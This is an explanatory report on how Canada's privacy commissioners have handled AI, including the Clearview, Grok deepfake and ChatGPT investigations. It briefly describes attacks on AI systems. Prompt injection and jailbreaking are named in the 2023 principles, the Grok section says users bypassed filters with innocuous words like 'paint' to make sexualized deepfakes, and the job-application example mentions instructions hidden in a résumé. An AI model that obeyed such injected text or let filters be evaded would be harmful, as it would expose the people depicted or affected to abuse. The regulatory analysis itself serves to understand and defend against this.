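# Canada's Privacy Commissioners Daniel Therrien and Philippe Dufresne on Artificial Intelligence

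## What the Privacy Commissioner can and cannot do about AI

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) is the country's federal privacy regulator. It oversees the Privacy Act, which covers federal departments and agencies, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which has covered private companies since 2001. Parliament passed both laws long before companies trained chatbots on text from the web, but PIPEDA applies to a company that collects or uses personal information commercially, whatever technology it uses. That includes companies that build AI models from enormous quantities of text and images, much of it about identifiable people. Canada has no general AI statute, so the Privacy Commissioner has become one of its main public authorities on AI.

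The commissioner is an agent of Parliament, confirmed by the Senate and the House of Commons, and reports to them rather than to a minister. Daniel Therrien, who held the post from 2014 to 2022, was a career government lawyer and had been an assistant deputy attorney general at the Department of Justice. Philippe Dufresne succeeded him in June 2022. Dufresne had been senior general counsel at the Canadian Human Rights Commission and then law clerk of the House of Commons, the chamber's chief legal adviser. He also chairs the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators. In *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Venice Privacy Symposium*, Dufresne (2026) put its membership at more than 130 authorities.

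### From complaint to court

Under PIPEDA, the commissioner can investigate a complaint or, if he has reasonable grounds, start an investigation himself. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the OPC's investigation of ChatGPT began in April 2023 with one person's complaint that OpenAI had used their information without consent. A month later, the OPC closed that file and started its own broader investigation with three provincial regulators, on the grounds that generative AI mattered to all Canadians.

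The commissioner then gathers evidence and can compel witnesses and documents, though much of the material comes as written submissions from the company's lawyers. In the OpenAI case, investigators also interviewed employees in San Francisco and spent about six months testing ChatGPT in the OPC's laboratory. They then sent the company a preliminary report with provisional findings and recommendations, and invited a response. A company can still affect the outcome at this stage by promising changes.

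The commissioner gives the final report a label. "Not well-founded" means the commissioner found no breach, and "well-founded" means the company broke the law. "Well-founded and conditionally resolved" means the company broke the law but the commissioner accepts the remedies it has made or promised, provided it carries them out.

Some investigations end without a finding. On 3 December 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published a compliance letter in which Meta made commitments about how users recover hacked and disabled accounts. Meta has six months to fulfil them, and the investigation is on hold in the meantime. If Dufresne is satisfied, he will discontinue it without finding that Meta did anything wrong.

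Under PIPEDA, the commissioner cannot order a company to comply or fine it. The law firm Blakes describes the role as largely that of an ombudsman. Dufresne was blunter, telling a committee of MPs that "at the end of the investigation I do not have any powers," according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. His example was the genetic testing company 23andMe, which he investigated jointly with his British counterpart. The two regulators reached the same findings, but the company received a fine in the United Kingdom and a recommendation in Canada.

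Many companies accept the recommendations anyway. If one refuses, the remaining step is the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices and award damages. The court hears the matter afresh rather than just checking the commissioner's report for errors, so the commissioner has to prove the breach. Dufresne went to court against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, after it rejected his recommendations on obtaining consent from everyone who appears in its videos and on taking videos down. He told the MPs that such litigation is slow and expensive, and that Canadians go unprotected while it runs. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* reported that he was back in the same court in August 2026 to make Google remove certain search results. Both commissioners asked Parliament for stronger powers.

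### The tests a company has to pass

PIPEDA has no rules specific to AI, so an AI case turns on general tests.

One is **appropriate purpose**. Under subsection 5(3), a company's purpose in handling personal information has to be one that a reasonable person would find appropriate, given the situation. The OPC and the courts weigh how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate need, whether the practice meets that need, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. A company whose purpose is inappropriate is in breach even if everyone affected consented.

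Consent is a separate requirement. It can be express, where a person openly agrees, or implied, where the company infers agreement from the circumstances. Federal, Alberta and British Columbia guidelines generally call for express consent if the information is sensitive, if the use falls outside what people would reasonably expect, or if it leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

The exception to consent that matters most for AI covers "publicly available" information. Information that anyone can read online is publicly accessible, but it is legally "publicly available" only if it also fits a short list in the regulations, which includes telephone directories, public registries, and publications such as books, magazines and newspapers. Even for publications, the federal exception applies only where the person provided the information. The OPC's position is that a social media page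 does not fit the list, because its content keeps changing and its owner can still restrict or delete it. A developer that scrapes the open web therefore collects a great deal of information that the exception does not cover.

### Why three provinces join in

Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own private-sector privacy laws, which the federal government accepts as substantially similar to PIPEDA. Broadly, provincial law governs what a company does with personal information inside the province, and PIPEDA governs information that crosses a border. Both apply to a company that scrapes the internet. The federal and three provincial regulators investigate together to pool their expertise and to avoid putting themselves and the company through the same inquiry four times.

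OpenAI objected that the British Columbia and federal commissioners could not both have jurisdiction over the same conduct. The regulators replied that the two statutes interlock, and that excluding the province whenever the federal commissioner acts would undermine cooperative federalism, the principle that federal and provincial laws can operate side by side.

The privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, which the OPC cannot. Quebec's regulator has also been able to impose substantial monetary penalties since 2023. A joint report can therefore have legal force in those three provinces but only be a recommendation elsewhere in Canada. Two of Therrien's cases show how much difference this makes.

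### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The Facebook case is about apps, not AI, but it is the fullest test so far of what happens when a large technology company refuses to do what the Commissioner asks. In November 2013, a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" launched on Facebook. It collected information about the people who installed it and their friends, and some of what it gathered worldwide ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Only 272 Canadians installed the app, but CIPPIC (2026), a law clinic that intervened in the case, reports Facebook's own estimate that it may have exposed the data of over 600,000 people in Canada.

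The OPC received a complaint about Facebook in 2018. In April 2019, Therrien and the British Columbia commissioner reported that the company had failed to obtain meaningful consent, safeguard users' information, or take responsibility for the information under its control. Facebook disputed the findings and refused the recommendations. In early 2020, Therrien took the company to the Federal Court.

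Therrien had left office by April 2023, when Justice Michael Manson of the Federal Court dismissed the OPC's case against Facebook for lack of proof. Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA* quotes the judge's finding of an "evidentiary vacuum". The OPC had offered no expert evidence on what Facebook could have done differently and no testimony from users about what they had understood. It also had not used its powers to compel evidence from the company. The loss was awkward for the OPC because it can obtain a binding order only through the Federal Court.

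The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision in September 2024. According to Wall's *Federal Court of Appeal overturns Federal Court decision*, the court found that Facebook had breached PIPEDA on both consent and safeguards. The judges held that consent depends on what a reasonable person would have understood, and that a court can work this out from the policies without hearing from experts or users. The terms of service were about 4,500 words long and the data policy about 9,100. The friends of people who installed the app never had a chance to agree to anything.

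The appeal court suspended its own order in December 2024, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. According to a lawyer interviewed for National Magazine's *A strong signal to social media giants*, Facebook has maintained throughout that nobody has proved the app or Cambridge Analytica collected any Canadian's data. In a filing excerpted in MLex's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada weighs in with Supreme Court over Facebook breach* (2025), the OPC argued that Parliament meant PIPEDA to be "interpreted dynamically" as technology changes. Much of the OPC's work on AI depends on this argument, because that work applies a law from 2001 to systems nobody had in mind at the time.

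The Supreme Court of Canada heard the appeal in *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision, according to the docket. It had not ruled by early December. More than eight years after the complaint, no binding order against Facebook is in force.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition to police. Its software crawls public web pages, copies any image that contains a face, and converts the face into a string of 512 numbers. When a client uploads a photograph of a stranger, the software converts that face the same way and returns the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. By the time of the investigation, the database held more than three billion images. Canadian police forces and other organisations had opened 48 accounts and run thousands of searches. Most of the accounts were free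 trials, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police was the only paying customer among them.

The four regulators published their findings in February 2021. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) explains that Clearview needed express consent, which it had not sought, because facial biometrics are especially sensitive and people who post photographs online do not expect them to end up in a police search tool. The regulators also rejected Clearview's purpose, which they described as mass identification and surveillance by a private company. They said the practice was unrelated to the reasons people had posted their pictures, was often to their detriment, and created risks for millions who would never be implicated in a crime.

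Clearview disputed nearly all of this. It said it did nothing in Canada and was not subject to Canadian law. It also said that it respected privacy settings, and that searching for someone's face did no more harm than searching for their name on Google. Its main argument was that a public web page is a "publication", so everything it collected was publicly available, and that any narrower reading would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms' guarantee of freedom of expression.

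The regulators answered that privacy legislation has quasi-constitutional status in Canada, so exceptions to it must be read narrowly. Clearview's reading would make the exception cover practically the whole internet. They added that the argument would fail even if web pages were publications, because someone other than the person pictured had uploaded many of the images.

The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting Canadians' images, and delete those it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market in July 2020 and was willing to stay out for a while. It said the other two steps were impossible because a photograph does not show whether the person in it is in Canada.

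In December 2021 all three provincial regulators used their powers to issue binding orders. British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner, Michael McEvoy, had noticed that Clearview was telling an Illinois court something different. To fend off a lawsuit there, it had blocked searches of photographs located in Illinois and stopped processing images whose metadata pointed to the state. "This is not a question of cannot but rather will not," he wrote in *Order P21-08*. He banned the service in the province and required Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting British Columbians' images and to delete those it held. The phrase "best efforts" is a concession that filters based on metadata will miss many people.

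Clearview challenged the orders in all three provinces. It lost in Alberta in May 2025, when Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench agreed that the province's law applied to Clearview and that the company had no reasonable purpose, which was enough to sustain the order. But Clearview won an important point when he held that the province's consent rule restricted freedom of expression too much, because it would also apply to ordinary search engines. He struck out the regulation's reference to magazines, books and newspapers, leaving "publication" with its ordinary meaning. On that reading, if people post pictures online without using privacy settings, a company can collect them without asking, but it still needs a reasonable purpose. In Alberta, whether AI developers can legally scrape the web therefore depends much less on consent and more on their purpose.

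The British Columbia courts sided with the commissioner throughout. A judge dismissed Clearview's challenge in December 2024, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed its appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). The court rejected Clearview's argument that a province cannot keep regulating a company that has left. It found that Clearview had a "real and substantial connection" to British Columbia because it was still collecting images of the faces of people there. It also found it reasonable to treat social media images as not publicly available. Clearview did not appeal on freedom of expression, so the court did not have to decide whether the Alberta judge was right about the Charter.

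In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. The docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* shows that the written arguments were complete at the start of June and that the judges have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

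## The 2023 principles for generative AI and how they have been applied

On 7 December 2023, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities published nine principles for organizations that build or use generative AI. The authorities introduced the principles at a symposium the OPC hosted in Ottawa, according to rdnewsNOW's *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for responsible development and use* (2023). The ChatGPT investigation was still open, so the regulators were giving advice about a technology they had not yet ruled on.

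The principles are guidance on existing law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023) explains what concepts already in Canadian privacy statutes, such as consent and appropriate purpose, mean for generative AI. The regulators wrote "should" throughout, but warned that an organization will have to do many of the things they list to comply with the law. They did not mark which ones, because obligations differ between, for example, a private company and a hospital. They also said that the principles do not bind them in any particular investigation.

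The regulators addressed two groups. The first is developers and providers, which train AI systems or put them on the market. The second is organizations that use these systems in their own work, whether internally or in a public chatbot. A company that further trains someone else's model on its own data belongs to the second group, and a company can belong to both.

### The nine principles

The document starts with legal authority and consent. Everyone involved should know and record their legal authority for handling personal information at each stage, from training a system to retiring it. Any consent they rely on should be as specific as possible and obtained without deceptive design. Anyone who obtains data from a third party should make sure the third party collected it lawfully. The regulators also treat inferring information about an identifiable person as collecting it, so an organization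 whose chatbot does this needs legal authority for it too.

Under the second principle, appropriate purposes, developers and providers should look for unintended harmful uses through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should then reduce the risk with technical barriers or usage policies. Organizations that use the tools should report misuse and biased results to the developer, and should not prompt a system to re-identify people in de-identified data.

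The third principle, necessity and proportionality, applies mainly to the organizations using the tools. A tool should be "more than simply potentially useful". The organization should have evidence that it needs the tool and that the tool is likely to work, and should consider whether a technology that intrudes less on privacy could do the same job.

Under the fourth principle, openness, developers and providers should publish documentation of their training datasets, including the sources, the legal authority for collecting and using the data, any licensing restrictions, and how they filtered or modified it. They should also tell people if their prompts will be used to train a model. An organization that uses AI in a decision about someone should tell that person what part the AI plays and how to contest the outcome.

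Under the next principle, accountability, all parties should assess a system's effects on privacy and other rights and give people a way to complain. Developers and providers should be able to explain how a system reached an output, and should say so if they cannot. They should commission independent audits and, where the training data is private, test whether outsiders can extract it. An organization that uses AI remains responsible for its decisions and should let people request human review of significant ones.

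The sixth principle is individual access. People should be able to see and correct the information an organization collected about them while they used a system, as well as personal information inside the model itself, particularly if it could appear in answers. Correcting information inside a language model is much harder because training spreads what it learns across billions of numbers, so there is no file on each person that an employee can open and edit. The regulators asked for a process but left companies to work out how to provide it.

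The seventh principle, limiting collection, use and disclosure, conflicts most directly with how companies have built large models. Under it, developers should collect only the personal information they need and, where possible, filter it out before training. They should not justify indiscriminate collection by pointing to the many possible uses of a general-purpose system. Everyone should set retention schedules for training data, prompts and outputs that prevent information from being kept without a reason but give people time to exercise their right of access. Organizations using the tools should generally not keep prompts at all.

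The eighth principle is accuracy, and the level required depends on the purpose. Developers and providers should be able to update a model after learning that its training data was wrong or out of date, and should warn customers about known weaknesses, such as a date after which the model has no information. The regulators accept that it may sometimes be better for a developer to alter an "accurate" dataset to correct a bias. Organizations should check outputs before publishing them or using them to make decisions about people.

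The last principle, safeguards, calls for security that matches the sensitivity of the information. The regulators named three threats: prompt injection, where carefully written text bypasses a system's filters or makes the system behave unexpectedly; model inversion, which exposes personal information from the training data; and jailbreaking, which overrides a tool's controls. Developers and providers should design their products to prevent misuse, watch for it, and fix what they find.

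### Uses the regulators wanted off limits

The regulators use the term "no-go zones" for purposes that are unacceptable in almost any circumstances. Established no-go zones include profiling that leads to discrimination contrary to human rights law, and handling personal information for purposes likely to cause people significant harm. An organization that finds its AI system in a no-go zone should stop the activity.

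The regulators expected the no-go zones for generative AI to include creating content for malicious purposes, such as a deepfake to get past an identity check or an intimate image of a real person without their consent. They also listed using chatbots to deliberately nudge people into revealing personal information they would not otherwise share, and generating and publishing false or defamatory information about someone. Chatbots also make false statements about real people by accident. The accuracy principle probably fits those errors better, since the list is about purposes.

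The regulators asked for particular care with children, who may be less able to recognize false or biased answers or to understand the long-term consequences of giving up their data. They set no age limits and prescribed no particular technical protections. They were also concerned about groups that have faced discrimination, and said that developers should check that training data does not reproduce old biases and that organizations may need extra human oversight in areas such as hiring, policing, immigration and housing.

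### An example: summarizing job applications

A bank might want a chatbot to summarize job applications for its recruiters. (PIPEDA covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks.) Before starting, the bank should identify its legal authority, assess the privacy risks, and ask whether it needs generative AI for this. If recruiters mostly want to know who has a particular qualification, a question on the application form would be enough.

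If it goes ahead, the bank should tell applicants that it uses the tool and what part the summaries play in hiring. It should remove names, addresses and anything else the chatbot does not need, and make sure the AI company does not keep the applications or train on them. The AI company should tell the bank where the tool is known to fail.

The bank also needs to check the summaries. If the chatbot writes that an applicant with a gap in her career "may lack commitment", it has created new personal information about her. The bank needs legal authority for that inference and a way to assess whether it is true. It should also test whether the tool treats some groups of applicants worse than others, and whether an applicant can get a favourable summary by hiding instructions to the chatbot in a résumé.

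A rejected applicant should be able to find out how the bank reached its decision and ask for a person to reconsider it, so the bank has to keep its records long enough to make this possible. The principles do not specify how accurate the summaries have to be, or how much time they have to save to justify the loss of privacy, so the bank has to make those judgements and be ready to defend them.

### Grok and sexualized deepfakes

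Two years after the regulators warned about intimate deepfakes, some people used Grok to make them. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available on its own or within the social media platform X. In late December 2025, xAI made it easier for X users to edit pictures on the platform, including other people's. Some users found that innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the filters, and used Grok to make sexualized images of real people.

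The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's (OPC) *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok produced about three million sexualized deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The OPC took no position on the estimate. X said it had removed 126 posts by early March in response to reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made in its standalone app.

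According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026), Dufresne had already been investigating X since February 2025, following a complaint about the use of personal information to train AI. On 15 January 2026 he expanded that investigation to cover the deepfakes and opened a related one into xAI. At a hearing on 2 February, recorded by openparliament.ca, he reminded MPs that the regulators had spoken out against such deepfakes in December 2023. He published his findings on the deepfakes on 11 June 2026, less than five months after he began investigating them, whereas the ChatGPT investigation had taken three years.

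The OPC first concluded that a fake image is personal information if it appears to be about an identifiable person, even if what it depicts never happened. X and xAI therefore needed consent, which had to be express because of the sensitivity of the images and the risk of harm. They had no process for obtaining it. The companies argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts, and that people used the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The OPC replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool, collected the prompts and pictures, and run the service as a business.

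The companies also failed the appropriate purpose test. The OPC accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that lets people make sexualized deepfakes of others without their consent. It found they could have built strong safeguards before the launch at comparable cost. The companies' risk assessments also counted against them, because xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk and X did not update its assessment to cover the new image model until March 2026. After learning of the problem on 28 December, the companies took more than ten days to introduce technical measures against it. X said these measures had roughly halved violations, but did not give the original number.

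This goes further than the 2023 warning, which was about creating content for malicious purposes. The OPC asked whether it was appropriate to run an image service capable of producing sexualized deepfakes, though neither company set out to make them and the OPC did not say that they had. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the case to mean that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse of their products.

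The OPC recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine, the image model, until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused, saying that new measures made a suspension unnecessary. These measures included better detection of requests to remove clothing and limits on what non-paying users could generate. The companies agreed to the other recommendations, including annual independent audits, regular monitoring for deepfakes, and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products. They also promised quarterly reports with evidence on whether the safeguards work.

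The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was not satisfied that they did, so it found the complaint well-founded but not resolved. In its *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Dufresne said he would monitor the companies' progress. Two of the recommendations have six-month deadlines, which fall around mid-December 2026.

### Health care and personalized prices

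The regulators have since taken the same approach to more specific uses of AI. In September 2026 they adopted a resolution on AI in health care and health research, and published it on 29 October. It covers diagnostic tools, chatbots, and AI "scribes" that take notes for doctors. FPT Privacy Regulators' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026) cites the 2023 principles and repeats several of their demands, including that developers know where their training data came from and use de-identified or synthetic data wherever possible. The regulators also asked governments to legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses these systems to have an AI governance framework based on a proper risk assessment.

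On 23 November 2026 Dufresne spoke to MPs about personalized algorithmic pricing, in which a seller uses personal information to tailor the price it shows someone, potentially by estimating what that person is willing or able to pay. He said in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee* (2026) that PIPEDA's rules on appropriate purpose, consent and openness already apply. He was concerned that sellers could charge more to people who urgently need something or have few alternatives. He said the OPC would open a consultation within weeks, and it plans to develop guidance in the new year. Stan (2026) reported in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* that Bill C-36, the June 2026 bill to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, would restrict the practice.

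His office had received no complaints about algorithmic pricing, perhaps because people rarely know what price a seller showed to somebody else. Guidance lets the OPC tell companies what it expects without waiting for a complaint.

### Does it matter that the principles are not binding?

One objection is that companies can ignore guidance. Nobody can fine a company for breaching the 2023 principles, and even the regulators can depart from them. The regulators warned about intimate deepfakes two years before the Grok episode, but their warning did not prevent it.

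The reply is that regulators use guidance to interpret laws that bind companies. Mondaq's *Canadian privacy regulators weigh in on how to comply with privacy laws* predicted when the principles came out that they would influence later investigations, and the four regulators did use them against OpenAI. The Grok case supports the reply less directly, because in the body of that report the OPC relied on its more general guidance about consent, sensitive information and inappropriate purposes. That guidance is not binding either, but the OPC used it to find that two companies had broken a statute.

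The reply is right about how regulators reach their findings, but the OPC could not make X and xAI suspend Grok Imagine without a court order.

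## The joint investigation of ChatGPT

The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta regulators limited their joint investigation to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in May 2023. They excluded later models, OpenAI's image and video tools, and customers' use of ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, before the regulators reported on 6 May 2026.

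### What the regulators could check

In laboratory tests from November 2023 to May 2024, investigators used ChatGPT as ordinary users would. They created accounts, read the notices, exported their data and asked it about people. OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons.

The regulators could examine ChatGPT's outputs but could not inspect the data that went into it. For information about that data, they relied largely on written statements from OpenAI's lawyers and on the company's internal tests. OpenAI admitted that it collected personal information, so that was not in dispute. However, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledged that the regulators could not directly assess how well the company's early safeguards had worked.

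OpenAI trained the models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learned from trillions of words of text to predict the next word or part of a word. OpenAI said more than 99% of this text came from publicly accessible websites and the rest from licensed sources such as news outlets. In fine-tuning, the company used examples written by human trainers and a sample of users' chats to make the answers more useful and less harmful.

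OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not apply to anything it did before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because until then it had no staff, office or other real connection to Canada. The regulators disagreed because the company had used Canadians' information to develop the product, still held that information and was using it for training.

### A legitimate purpose, but too much data

All four regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose and that the chatbot was generally good at producing natural language. They objected to the scale of the scraping and the kind of information it collected.

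OpenAI said any personal information in its training data was incidental. It did not organize the data by person or build profiles, and it converted the text into numbers before training. It said its models needed informal conversations to learn how people talk, and that removing all personal information would ruin them. It cited a Google experiment with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training example can influence a model. The resulting model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

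The regulators accepted that varied text was useful, but found that OpenAI had taken few precautions. It had removed duplicates, pirated material and adult sites. For GPT-4, it had also removed some sites that compile people's personal details. It had not excluded social media or websites aimed at children, and its data probably included discussion forums. The regulators concluded that the training data must have contained medical information, opinions on sensitive subjects and information about children. They found the collection too broad and the harm to privacy out of proportion to the benefits.

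The regulators also had to consider whether OpenAI could have used a less intrusive method at a comparable cost. Their main evidence that it could have was a filter the company later developed to mask personal details before training. This part of their reasoning is weak, because a later invention does not show that OpenAI could have had the same tool in time for GPT-3.5. The regulators acknowledged possible technical hurdles, but thought "innovation and forethought" would have overcome them. OpenAI could, however, have left out children's websites without inventing anything new.

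The regulators were more lenient about users' chats. OpenAI had used only a small share of them, separated them from users' accounts, and removed some identifiers with another company's filter. All four regulators found this use proportionate, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI had proper consent for it.

### Consent for posts and chats

OpenAI said it had implied consent to use what people had posted online. It argued that it could not notify everyone mentioned in trillions of words, and that letting people opt out struck a fair balance. It also cited the Alberta court's ruling on Clearview AI, in which the judge said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts.

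The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators replied that people already knew about search engines, whereas ChatGPT was new and could invent things about people. Nobody who wrote on a forum ten years earlier could have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post. Often someone else had posted a person's information. People also had no reason to opt out of training they had never heard of. Because some of the information was also sensitive, OpenAI should have had express consent.

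OpenAI argued that users had volunteered the information in their chats after seeing its notices. The investigators found that the notice about training appeared only once, and that people without an account saw it only after sending their first prompt. Until April 2024, users who turned off training in their account settings also had to give up their chat history, which the regulators called a deceptive design. OpenAI reported that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The regulators thought many of the others may not have known they could opt out.

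These three regulators also required express consent for answers that disclosed sensitive or unexpected information about someone. OpenAI said that in its internal tests, GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information 98% of the time and GPT-4 did so 100% of the time. It did not corroborate those figures, and it had no measure of how often the models repeated opinions or rumours about people.

### Openness and accuracy

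OpenAI told the public that it trained on publicly available information, licensed information, and material from users and trainers. The regulators found this too vague for someone to realize that an old blog post might be in the data. OpenAI answered that its wording matched industry practice and that more detail would be a burden with little benefit. The OPC agreed that the company did not have to list every source, but said it should describe the main categories in a way people could understand.

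To assess accuracy, the regulators started with OpenAI's own tests in nine subjects, including history, mathematics and computer code. GPT-4 was right about 70–80% of the time, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The regulators took this to mean that 20–50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject.

OpenAI objected that these tests did not measure overall accuracy or the accuracy of statements about people. The objection was fair, but the company confirmed that it had never tested the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said about individuals. It cited an outside study that found a 3% error rate, but that study measured how often ChatGPT made things up when summarizing a document it was given.

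When the investigators tested ChatGPT, it generated a false claim that an academic had worked on a particular research project, and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. News reports described worse errors, including false claims of bribery and sexual harassment.

The law does not require every answer to be correct. A mistake in a wedding speech matters less than one in an assessment of a job applicant, so users need to know how reliable the answers are. The regulators found that ChatGPT's warning, in small grey type at the bottom of the screen, gave them too little information. GPT-3.5 never gave sources, and GPT-4 gave them only sometimes.

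OpenAI later published tests of its newer models on questions about people. Without web access, these models answered between 15.5% and 70% correctly, with an average of 41%. GPT-5 Thinking did much better on newer tests, with hallucination rates of 0.7–1.0% with web search and 1.1–3.7% without it. But those tests covered general concepts and notable people, so they are weaker evidence of how the model handles questions about people with little online presence.

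### Access, deletion and retention

Users could download their ChatGPT data, but some of it came in files that most people would struggle to open or read. Getting access to their personal information in the training data was harder. OpenAI would search that data only for details it could tie to the person asking, such as an email address. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared somewhere in the training data.

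OpenAI said it could not remove one person's information from a trained model. If it could verify a request, it would block the information from ChatGPT's answers and filter it out of future training. The regulators accepted that the technical problems were real, but found that a company collecting so much information had to do more. The blocking also did nothing for people whose requests OpenAI could not verify.

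The OPC later accepted OpenAI's improvements, which included blocking a single wrong detail about a public figure and prompting ChatGPT to search the web for current information about someone who had asked for a correction. It added that information OpenAI cannot link to an individual may not legally be that individual's personal information. This does little to help someone with a common name, because a reader may still connect a false answer to them.

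OpenAI kept chats used for training for up to three years, but had no schedule for deleting the raw data from websites. It said it needed the data to repeat experiments, audit its models and improve its filters. The regulators were concerned that a breach of this data could expose old and sensitive information, including content from pages that people had taken down. OpenAI has since adopted a retention policy and now moves datasets it no longer needs for training into a restricted archive.

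On accountability, OpenAI pointed to its privacy officer, compliance team and use of outside testers. The regulators answered that the company had released ChatGPT before testing what the chatbot said about people or finishing a retention policy. They quoted an OpenAI co-founder as saying that the company's biggest concern before the launch was that "the model likes to fabricate things." OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but said the regulators should not rely on it.

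### How much the new filter changes

The regulators originally recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources full of personal information, such as social media and forums. They also wanted it to make existing models "unlearn" information collected without consent or show why this was impossible. OpenAI disagreed with the findings and did not promise to stop scraping those sources. It relied mainly on its new filter, which masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training, and said it had used the filter throughout the training of its current models.

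OpenAI reported that the filter found 98–99% of the personal details in a public benchmark. At that rate, it would miss 10 to 20 million details in a hypothetical training set that contained a billion.

The filter could perform worse on real text than it did in testing. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026) notes that the benchmark consists of roughly 300,000 synthetic text samples. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the filter on a small part of that benchmark, so the test used the same kind of text as the training. A second test, on 80,000 chat excerpts, also used synthetic text. Real websites contain misspellings, nicknames, slang and broken formatting.

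Repetition adds to the problem. Suppose someone's phone number appears in 50 passages and the filter has a 1–2% chance of missing it each time. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 40–64%. In practice the misses probably cluster, so a filter that fails to recognize an unusual name once may fail repeatedly for the same person.

Masking a name does not always hide a person's identity. A post about the illness of a small town's only dentist may identify her without naming her. The filter limits what the models learn from, but OpenAI still collects and keeps the unfiltered data.

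The filter still improves on the one OpenAI had previously used on chats, detecting 25% more identifiers with over 96% fewer false alarms. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for private information, so a detail that gets past the filter will not necessarily appear in an answer. The OPC accepted that some private information would remain, but decided that the measures together could reduce the risk enough.

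### Why the regulators reached different results

The four regulators agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's changes could fix the lack of consent.

| Regulator | Outcome | Consent for scraped information |
|---|---|---|
| OPC | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models if it keeps the risks low |
| British Columbia | Well-founded and unresolved | OpenAI did not meet the conditions for implicit consent |
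| Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved | OpenAI did not meet the conditions for deemed or notice consent |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy | OpenAI did not show that people had been properly informed or, where necessary, had consented |

The OPC reasoned that the filter and other safeguards had made training less risky, and that people now knew more about AI and were more likely to expect companies to train on public posts. It relied on the same dynamic reading of the law that it had urged against Facebook, but here that reading helped OpenAI.

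But OpenAI helped to create the new expectations by releasing a product it had trained without valid consent. On this reasoning, a practice can become lawful partly because companies have made it familiar. The OPC also requires the company to reduce the risks and be open about what it does, but knowing about AI today does not help someone control a post they wrote in 2010, or one that somebody else wrote about them.

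British Columbia and Alberta have more specific rules for consent without an express agreement. Generally, either the person must have voluntarily given the information to the organization for the purpose in question, or the organization must have notified them and given them a reasonable chance to refuse. Someone who reviews a product on a shop's website has not given the review to OpenAI to train a chatbot, and OpenAI itself had argued that it could not notify everyone in its data. The two regulators concluded that safeguards and changing expectations could not replace these conditions, and that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for scraped data under their laws. But they declined to rule on newer models they had not examined.

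Quebec's regulator was more open to the idea that a well-informed person knows others may reuse what they publish. But it said OpenAI had to check that people had been told this when they first gave their information, and that nobody else had posted the information without their consent. OpenAI could not show that it had checked. The regulator also rejected the company's argument that its training data fell under an exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material, although some licensed news articles might qualify.

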